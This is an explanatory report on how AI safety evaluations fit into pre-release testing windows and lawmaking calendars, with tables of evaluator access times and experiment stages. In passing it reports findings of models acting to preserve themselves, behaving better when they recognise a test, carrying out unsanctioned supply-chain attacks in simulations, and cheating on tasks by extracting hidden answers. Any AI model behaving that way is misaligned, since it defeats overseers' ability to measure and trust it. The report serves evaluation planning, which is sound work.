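# Fitting AI safety experiments to pre-release testing windows and legislative calendars

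## Why safety evidence often arrives after the decision

AI safety experiments measure what an AI system can do, what it tends to do when left to itself, and how much it helps people who might misuse it. Companies use the results when deciding whether to release a new model and with what safeguards, and governments use them when writing rules. But a careful experiment takes weeks or months, and outside testers often get a new model only days or weeks before the public does. Good evidence can therefore arrive after the model has been released or a legislature has voted.

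### Models, developers and evaluators

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The cutoff is a convention, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the state of the art. The developer, the company that trains and releases the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, saves copies of it during training, called checkpoints. Testers who receive an early checkpoint have more time, but the model they test may differ from the one customers later use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can change significantly even in the last 20 business days before release.

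Developers test their own models, and evaluators are outside bodies that also test them. The case for evaluators is much like the case for outside auditors in finance, because a company that checks only its own work has reasons to find it satisfactory.

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments and leading AI companies agreed to collaborate on testing new models before and after release, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the meeting. The institute's first milestone was to build a testing process in time for the next generation of models, some of which were due the following year. It was renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025 and now lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

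Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also began as an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). By October 2026 it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most of its published work carries the older initials. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

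Three private organisations also come up often. METR, a non-profit that split off from the Alignment Research Center in 2023, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations. Apollo Research looks for deception, sabotage and "scheming", where a model covertly pursues aims its operators did not give it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests whether models can help with dangerous biology.

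Both government institutes test models by voluntary agreement, and they don't always get access. In September 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI a chance to test it first, although OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Someone planning an experiment may not know when, or whether, they will get a model to test.

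### Three kinds of experiment

An automated capability test measures what a model can do. The evaluator builds a task suite, a fixed collection of tasks with scoring rules, and runs it on each new model. Some suites consist of questions. DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with US CAISI, has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale has already run it on roughly 30 frontier models. Other suites consist of practical tasks. In a "capture the flag" task, the model must break into a target computer system and find a hidden piece of text, and software checks whether the model found it. A task like this needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it through the task step by step.

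Automated tests are quick and broad, but rather unlike real use. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account of how the institute worked in its first year, advises against basing strong claims on these tests alone and treats them as a guide to where closer study is needed. Such study may include expert red teaming, in which specialists manually try to elicit harmful abilities from the model or get around its safeguards.

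A propensity test measures what a model tends to do without being told to. The evaluator gives the model ordinary work in a situation where some kind of misconduct is possible, then counts how often it occurs. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, working in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people go on to install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Propensity findings are typically comparisons of rates like this one. A single bad act shows that the behaviour is possible, but an evaluator needs many runs of both models to show that a new one is worse than the last. Apollo Research's July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol also compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming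 than in the models used for comparison. Propensity results can mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, and the difference is the uplift. One group might use the model and another an ordinary internet search, on a harmless task that resembles a dangerous one closely enough to be informative. These trials come closest to answering the question officials usually care about, which is whether a person can do harm with the model that they could not do without it. They also help to interpret cheaper tests by indicating what level of measured ability should cause concern. But the organisers have to recruit and supervise participants and analyse noisy results, and UK AISI considers such trials too slow to run for every danger worth studying.

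### Why a weak attempt is reassuring

Every capability test depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A model that fails a task with a careless prompt may succeed with a better one. Evaluators also adjust the settings that control how much its answers vary, give it tools and a better scaffold, or train it further on similar material. Safeguards interfere with testing too, because evaluators learn little about a model's abilities when it refuses to answer, so developers often give US CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

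If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do the task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found how to bring it out. A capability score is therefore better read as a lower bound on the model's ability than as an upper bound. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks with good tools and well-chosen prompts, but an evaluator in a hurry gets it to complete only 30%. If the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50%, the hurried result supports a release without them, and nobody could spot the mistake from the score alone.

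Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build scaffolds suited to the model or re-run failed tests, so their elicitation stays shallow and they miss dangerous abilities. Haste can also lead evaluators to overstate what a model can do, if they tune prompts on the same tasks they later use as the test. UK AISI keeps separate tasks for tuning and testing to avoid this. On balance, though, a short test is more likely to miss an ability than to show one the model lacks, so its mistakes will tend to make the model look safer than it is.

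### Two decisions with different clocks

A developer's decision to release a model comes at short notice. The company sets the date and can move it for commercial reasons that it need not share with an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that relies on non-public information. For example, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the public summary of its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Government involvement has not made the process much more transparent. A US executive order of June 2026 asks developers for voluntary access up to 30 days before release, but the framework for the tests is confidential and nobody has to publish the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

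Safety evidence that arrives after a model's release can no longer inform the decision to release it. The developer can still use the evidence to tighten the model's safeguards and to provide a baseline for judging the next one.

The calendar for a law or rule is largely known in advance, but the text keeps changing. NIST's voluntary guidance documents show this on a small scale. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened for comment as a draft at the end of January 2026, with a closing date of 31 March. Anyone with relevant evidence had two months' notice of the deadline but could not know which recommendations would survive, since NIST had asked for comments on what was missing and what was wrong. More people can change a bill, and an experiment designed around one of its clauses may finish after the sponsors have rewritten that clause.

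Models also change while legislators deliberate. Brundage and colleagues observe that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. A study may therefore reach a committee on time but describe a model that few people still use. However, an uplift trial that ends a month after a model's release, too late for the developer's decision, may still be in time for a bill due for a vote the following spring.

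### The timing condition

The access window is the calendar period in which an evaluator can use a model before its release. Usable time is the part of that window available for experiments. It is shorter than the window because connecting the model to the evaluator's systems takes time, the service may go down, the developer may replace the checkpoint halfway through, and the developer may want some days at the end to read the report. Lead time is the period from deciding to run an experiment to having a result fit to act on. It includes all the work that doesn't require the new model, such as framing the question, writing and checking tasks, recruiting participants, obtaining approvals, and testing older models for comparison.

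For an experiment to inform a release decision, it has to satisfy one condition:

*work that needs the new model + analysis + the evaluator's own review ≤ usable time*

"Review" here means the evaluator's check of its own results. The time the developer needs to read the report has already been subtracted from the access window. The condition does not include total lead time, provided that the evaluator has done the rest of the work before the window opens.

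Suppose a 12-week project needs the model for only two weeks, including analysis and review, and the access window is ten working days. If the evaluator starts the project on the day the model arrives, the result comes ten weeks after the window closes. If the other ten weeks of work are already done, the result comes on the last day of the window, provided no time is lost. If set-up takes two days, only eight remain for ten days' work, and the evaluator must cut the experiment by a fifth or miss the deadline.

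A six-month project can therefore fit the ten-day window if it needs the new model for only a week, while a three-week project that needs the model throughout cannot. An evaluator can write an automated task suite months ahead and run it in days. Participants in an uplift trial need the model for as long as they are working with it, so that part of the trial has to fall inside the window. Some elicitation also has to wait for the model, because prompts that worked well on its predecessor may not work well on it.

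There are four ways to get an experiment's results before the decision. An evaluator can do some of the work before the model arrives. It can run the experiment in stages, with a quick first part that yields usable results by the deadline and slower parts afterwards. It can reuse results from earlier models or checkpoints, if it has grounds to think they apply to the new model. Or evaluators, developers and governments can change the schedule, by lengthening the access window or tying tests less closely to release dates. Only this last option needs the developer's consent or a legal requirement. Charnock and colleagues favour longer windows but accept that they take up developers' staff time and may delay releases.

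## How long evaluators have before a model is released

The timing condition depends on the length of the access window, which neither the developer nor the evaluator has published for many models. The published lengths are scattered across evaluators' reports and system cards, which are developers' reports on a new model and its safety tests. A Substack writer, miclchen, collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list, and miclchen spot-checked it and asked readers to consult the originals. Two entries match the originals. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* gives METR's access as 7 days, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives 22 September 2025 as the day UK AISI received that model. Most of the other figures below are miclchen's quotations and need checking before anyone relies on them.

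### Launch gap, access and testing

A published "window" may refer to any of three periods. The launch gap runs from the day an evaluator first gets the model to the day the public does. The access window is the time during which the evaluator can use the model, and it may close before launch day. Testing time is how long the evaluator spends running experiments on the model.

Evaluators may spend less time testing a model than the time between their first access and its release. According to miclchen, METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Release came four weeks after first access, but METR describes its evaluation as taking three weeks. It is unclear whether METR could still use the model in the last week. With Claude Opus 4.5, US CAISI had a one-week window that included "at least 2–3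 days of red-teaming". Even careful writers mix these lengths up, as when Charnock and colleagues give outside testers' time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "less than a week" in one place and as one week in another.

It can also be unclear whether a reported testing period is in calendar days or working days. For METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's own report gives three weeks. These figures agree if OpenAI counted working days, but differ by almost a week if it counted calendar days. Planners need both units because automated tests can run through a weekend, when most of the people who check them don't work.

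The table gives all periods in working days, counting Monday to Friday and ignoring public holidays. "Days" in a source are assumed to be calendar days unless the source specifies otherwise. The launch gap excludes launch day. A dash means there is no figure.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Launch gap | Access | Testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | – | 5 (7 days) | – | OpenAI |
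| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | – | – | 15 (three weeks) | miclchen, quoting METR |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 20 | – | 15 (three weeks) | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 5 | under 5 | – | Anthropic; Charnock and colleagues; launch date from miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | – | – | 10 (two weeks) | miclchen, quoting METR |
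| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | at least 7 | – | 6 (8 days from 13 November) | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US CAISI | – | 5 (one week) | at least 2–3 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US CAISI | – | 5 (one week) | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 8 | under 8 | – | miclchen |
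| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | – | – | 6 (2 to 9 April) | miclchen, quoting OpenAI |

METR had three weeks for testing, the longest period in the table, while the government institutes typically had about a week. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, the shortest definite figure. Apollo Research had the same model for less than eight working days and offered no formal assessment of it.

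### What evaluators do with a week

METR had seven days to test GPT-4.5, using an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released. It ran what OpenAI calls "quick experiments" with a scaffold it had tuned for an older model, o1. To make up for the short time, OpenAI shared some of its internal results, and METR checked that its own were consistent with them. METR estimated that GPT-4.5 could complete tasks that take people about half an hour, with 50% reliability. The estimate was usable, but METR had no time to test whether a scaffold built for GPT-4.5 would have raised it.

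UK AISI's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied just as heavily on existing material, including an early version of a testing tool that Anthropic had shared and a set of scenarios in which a model might act against its operators. The institute found that the model acted to preserve itself about half as often as Claude Sonnet 4 had. But in 16.6% of cases the model remarked, unprompted, that it might be in a test, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Apollo Research saw less deception than in the comparison models but couldn't rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Both groups called their findings preliminary. In under a week they could establish that the new model behaved better in their tests than earlier models, but not why, which matters for predicting how it behaves elsewhere.

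### Whether windows are shrinking

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made the same complaint earlier that year in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, adding that even Anthropic was releasing models only a month or two apart.

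The published figures only partly support this. OpenAI's outside red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch, but METR had o1-preview for only six days that September. METR then had one week with GPT-4.5, three with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The short windows of 2026 went to other evaluators. Outsiders can't measure the trend without figures for the same evaluator and developer over several releases. The testers' accounts are still evidence, because testers know how long they had, including for tests whose length they can't publish.

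Evaluators may have less time in future because leading companies are releasing frontier models more often. According to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026), the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 in the first part of 2026, or from roughly 120 working days to 35. A test lasting 20 working days would have taken up a sixth of the 2023 gap and would take up more than half of the 2026 one. An evaluator that spent 20 working days on every release from three developers would have to fit 60 working days of testing into every 35, so its tests would overlap almost constantly.

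### The windows nobody has published

It is hard to guess whether undisclosed windows are shorter or longer than disclosed ones. Developers have little reason to advertise a rushed test, which suggests that undisclosed windows are shorter. Evaluators also have a reason to keep quiet. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". On the other hand, a government body could have a model for months without telling anyone. The table has window lengths for only two of US CAISI's more than 40 evaluations. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements with US CAISI when the other three companies signed up, but it doesn't give lengths of access. miclchen has only one entry for Google, "a number of weeks"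 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024.

The evidence here on the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 models of late 2026 covers who had access, but not for how long. According to CBS News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for US government review. UK AISI also tested the model. METR's list of evaluations, on the page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, includes a report on Claude Opus 5.5, made in partnership with Anthropic and dated 22 September 2026, but none on a GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model. The table omits these models, but their system cards and the evaluators' reports may give their testing windows.

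### Where the usable time goes

Even when evaluators know how long the testing window is, they can't use all of it for experiments. Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that the developer limits how much they can send through it. They soon reach the limit and cannot run large tests before release.

A rate limit can greatly reduce how much testing an evaluator can finish before release. Suppose a suite has 200 tasks, the evaluator wants ten attempts at each, and each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The whole test needs a billion tokens. At a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, it takes just under seven days running continuously. If three teams share that limit equally, it takes almost three weeks, and an evaluator with only one week could make about three attempts at each task. Asking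 the developer for the rate limit and the number of teams sharing it is therefore as important as asking for the dates.

Evaluators also lose time when a developer replaces the checkpoint they are testing. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another the following Monday. SecureBio assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 within its six working days. Repeating every test on a second checkpoint halves the time for each, but an evaluator that tests only one may miss something. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that some versions of the model did better in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while others did better in hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic therefore counted the highest score that any version achieved. An outside evaluator with a single checkpoint can't do that, and its checkpoint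 may be a weaker one in the area it tests.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more reassuring. Anthropic found no significant differences between the versions it shared with outside testers and the released model in the behaviours that it or the testers studied. But those versions came from late in development. A longer window usually has to start with an earlier checkpoint, so some of the extra time will go on confirming that the results still hold.

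Checking the results can take longer than producing them. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on its standard scaffold, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was estimating how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. An evaluator that leaves no time to look for cheating could report either figure without knowing it was unreliable.

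The last days of a window go to reporting. When developers print outside findings in the system card, the evaluator has to finish before the card is final. METR sent OpenAI its preliminary results on GPT-5 with only three full working days left before launch. Approval of a public report is a separate step, which may delay publication even though the developer already has the results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. OpenAI nevertheless had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. An evaluator can keep this review from using up test time by agreeing in advance who will read the draft, what they may remove and how many days they have.

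It is uncertain how much of a typical window all this takes up. METR worked on GPT-5 for three weeks, which was three-quarters of the gap before launch. US CAISI red-teamed Claude Opus 4.5 for two or three days, about half of the week it had with the model, but it may have spent the other days on automated tests. For a planner, listing the time a particular test is likely to lose is more useful than subtracting a standard share of the window.

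### What the standards ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out commitments for the companies that sign it. Its Appendix 3.4, as quoted by miclchen, states that "at least 20 business days" (four weeks) "is appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are, broadly, large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

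That sentence is weaker than a fixed minimum, because "most" allows exceptions and the sentence doesn't specify which risks or methods could take less time. It also doesn't mention outside evaluators, although Charnock and colleagues apply it to them. They describe the 20 days as appropriate under the Code in one passage and as required by it in another, and the quoted words fit "appropriate" better. A short window for one outside evaluator therefore doesn't by itself prove that a company has broken the Code, though a company that routinely allows three to five days would have trouble presenting that as the normal case.

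AEF-1, a 2025 standard for the conditions under which outside evaluations take place, applies the same number more narrowly. As quoted by miclchen, it says at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for the stages of an evaluation when the system is "substantially novel". This leaves room for a shorter test when the update is minor or the evaluator has finished the early stages in advance.

Under the voluntary framework in the US executive order of 2 June 2026, developers give the government access to models for "up to 30 days" before the models go to "other trusted partners", as quoted by R&D World. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that allowed only two would still be within the framework's limit. Thirty calendar days contain between 20 and 22 working days, which is about the minimum that the European Code considers appropriate in most cases. R&D World gives the earlier figure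 as 90 days, or about 64 working days.

CBS News describes the access under the order as coming before release, but the quoted text refers to release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos system to approved security partners, about 50 of them in its Project Glasswing programme. For a model released in this way, the government's 30 days would end when the partners received it, and an evaluator who counted back from the public launch would start too late. The order also covers only some new models. The administration defines which ones, based on their hacking ability, which officials measure with a classified benchmark. The order concerns access for the government, so METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI gain no time from it.

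GPT-5 is the only model in the table that reaches the European figure of 20 days, and only when measured by its launch gap. METR's evaluation took 15 working days. UK AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6. Some unpublished windows may have been long enough, but a planner who assumes 20 days of testing assumes more than any evaluator in the table reported.

### American tests before British ones

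In September 2026 the White House asked for US agencies to test new models before UK AISI does. How much testing time UK AISI loses, if any, depends on how developers carry this out. Suppose a developer makes a model available 21 working days before release. If US agencies test alone for the first 15, UK AISI gets six. If they need only a two-day head start and the two countries then test side by side, UK AISI gets 19. The developer could also hand the model over earlier and leave UK AISI's testing time unchanged.

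The effect on UK AISI's access is known only from individual cases. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports, citing people who spoke to the Financial Times, that Anthropic's refusal of early access to Claude Mythos 5.1 caused concern in the British government and at the institute. The institute had worked with Anthropic on earlier models. The timing alone doesn't prove that the request caused the refusal, and British access had not ended altogether, given OpenAI's decision to let the institute test GPT-6 Astra. Someone planning an experiment at UK AISI could now get a full window, a late start or no access before release.

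## How long rigorous experiments take, stage by stage

Whether an experiment fits an access window depends on which of its stages need the new model. Most experiments go through the stages below, although automated tests usually have no participants to recruit.

| Stage | What the team does | Needs the new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and question | Describes who might cause harm and how, and decides what to measure | No |
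| Task building | Writes tasks and scoring rules and tries them on older models | No |
| Human baselines | Measures how people do without the model | No |
| Approvals and recruitment | Obtains ethics and safety clearance and finds participants | No |
| Elicitation | Finds the prompts, settings and scaffold that suit the model | Yes |
| Main runs | Runs the model on the tasks, or has participants use it | Yes |
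| Scoring and checks | Marks the results and looks for cheating and faulty tasks | Only to repeat faulty runs |
| Analysis | Turns scores into estimates with margins of error | No |
| Review | Has colleagues look for mistakes | No |
| Publication | Writes up the work and clears it for release | No |

Scoring, analysis and review have to be finished before the deadline, but publication can wait until after the decision. Human baselines can usually be collected months ahead, except in a randomised trial, where the group without AI should work during the same weeks as the group with it.

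### METR's time-horizon measurement

METR's time-horizon measurements, such as the one it made of GPT-5.6 Sol, give a fair idea of how long an automated test takes once the slow preparation is over, because METR already has a task suite when a model arrives. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, staff first estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task, then fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

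Most of the human times come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR pays them to do the tasks as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. For some tasks it has to use an expert's estimate.

Testing better models requires longer tasks, which take people longer to complete. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. One successful human attempt at each of the 17 additional long tasks would take at least 136 hours of skilled work, not counting failed attempts. The larger suite gave more precise results, with the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon falling from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central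 estimate.

None of that work needs the new model. Once the model arrives, METR's staff connect to it, and if it is unreleased they also set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in its interface. They then begin elicitation, using a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Finally, they run the model six times on each task in a separate test set, with a limit on time and tokens for each run.

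METR puts the total at about 1,000 runs. Six runs per task would make 1,020 for the earlier suite and 1,368 for the enlarged one. The runs are independent, so METR can do them in parallel and, in theory, finish in about a day.

The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Set-up and elicitation come before the main runs and add to the total. The runs often need restarting because the software that manages them breaks or a task turns out to be faulty. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens, since running out may have caused it to fail. They look for cheating using language models, keyword searches and their own reading, and several people examine the suspicious runs before settling the scores.

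Checking the runs can easily take longer than computing them. Suppose the search flags 100 of the 1,000 runs, and two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on each flagged run. That is about 67 hours of work, or roughly two days for a team of four. Reviewing a model that cheats as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did could take much longer.

METR's log of published results is roughly consistent with its estimate. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the log 15 days after the model's release and Claude Opus 4.5 after 25 days. It added Claude Sonnet 4.5 after one day, which suggests that it had started work before the release. These intervals don't measure how long the work took, because METR may start early or have no staff free. Its list of recent models without a published time horizon has included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

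Measurement may become slower. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs themselves. Scoring a task like that requires scarce experts instead of software.

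### The Active Site laboratory trial

Trials with human participants take far longer. In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work of the kind involved in making a virus. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest trial of its type.

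All the participants had a four-hour introduction to using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, did not have their usual safety filters. The participants then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, a total of 156 hours.

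Participants worked on five tasks with low-risk materials and without instruction from staff. Three tasks made up the core sequence: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were micropipetting (measuring out tiny amounts of liquid) and RNA quantification. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

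The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four participants with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference well within the range of chance (P = 0.759). The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI having more than doubled the success rate or having cut it by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes in both groups when they chose the number of participants, so the trial had less power to detect an effect than planned.

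The individual tasks look somewhat better for AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates with and without it:

- micropipetting: 82% and 78%
- cell culture: 69% and 55%
- molecular cloning: 16% and 18%
- virus production: 18% and 12%
- RNA quantification: 10% and 7%

None of these differences was statistically significant, though cell culture came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who met the attendance requirement, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four of the tasks.

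Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any improvement. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Overall, a modest benefit is more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

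Most experts did not expect this result. Before it was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without it. After seeing the result, the median respondent lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

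### Where the trial's time went

Only the sessions needed the AI models, but they ran for eight weeks, or 39 working days. That is nearly twice the European Code's 20 working days and longer than the median gap between a leading company's frontier releases in early 2026.

The whole project took a team of four more than a year, according to a post by one of its organisers that METR (2026) published in February. The organiser does not say how much of that time came before the first session, but the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 34 weeks after that session. If the project ended by then, preparation took at least 18 weeks. During preparation, the team designed and piloted the laboratory tasks, obtained approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee, and recruited the participants.

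More preparation might have helped. On the second day the team had to relax the standard for moving on from micropipetting because so few participants met it. Cloning and virus production also proved much harder than the pilots had suggested. Hong and colleagues conclude that future trials may need larger pilots or more weeks in the laboratory, either of which would lengthen the project.

Another 180 days passed between the last session and the paper. The main comparison probably needed little of that time, because it rests on nine successes and a standard test, and the team had written its analysis code before learning who was in which group. The paper contains much more, including a study of how participants used the models, and an advisory board had to consider whether publishing it was safe. If a release decision had depended on the main result, the team could probably have delivered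 it much sooner.

The models changed during the trial, with participants in the AI group receiving GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists model updates during a study as a threat to the study's conclusions and advises fixing the version. A fixed version gives a clearer result, but about an older model. Active Site's choice kept the trial closer to what people outside it were using, but the result describes a changing mixture of models.

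By the time the paper appeared, that mixture of models was out of date, because Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex, and Google Gemini 3 Pro. The trial still provides a baseline for how beginners perform without AI, and newer models don't make that baseline obsolete.

### Shorter trials

A trial with shorter tasks needs the model for less time. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein, which took about three days. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Ten people are too few to establish a difference, and staff helped those who got stuck. Romero-Severson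 and colleagues warn that even studies like this can take months to plan and run.

Experiments on computer-based work can be shorter still. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for training AI models. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot measured the advantage of one model over the other, not the broader advantage of using AI over working without it.

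Amazon ran a trial with short sessions before releasing a model. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with or without the model. Each participant spent one or two days planning and used the model on at most one of those days. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model. The study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological plans. This design fits a short window much better than Active Site's, but a good score for a written plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

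### A propensity test built from scratch

Most of the preparation for a propensity test goes into the scenarios. The test usually needs no recruited participants or laboratory, but the team must define what counts as misconduct, make the setting believable enough that models don't recognise it as a test, and run older models for comparison. When the new model arrives, the team runs it through the scenarios and reads enough records to be sure the scoring is right.

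UK AISI's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 took less than five working days, but the institute drew on existing scenarios and tools, so that figure is a guide only to the final stages of a project. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that a purpose-built study of another kind took 11 weeks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.) In that study, METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 to find out how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It was not a propensity test, and much of the time went on interviews and company records, so its length is not a direct estimate of how long a propensity test would take.

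A planner can instead add up the stages. Suppose a team needs two weeks to define the misconduct, four to write and debug the scenarios, two to test older models, one to test the new model, and one for scoring, analysis and review. The project takes ten weeks, and the last two fall after the new model arrives. These figures are assumptions. The four weeks for scenarios are the least certain, because the team may have to start again if models keep recognising the test.

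### Time with the model and time overall

The table sets the time that needs the model against the total. A dash means there is no figure.

| Experiment | Time that needs the model | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon measurement | Most of 1–2 weeks, sometimes longer | At least 1–2 weeks, plus earlier task building |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | 8 weeks | Over 52 weeks |
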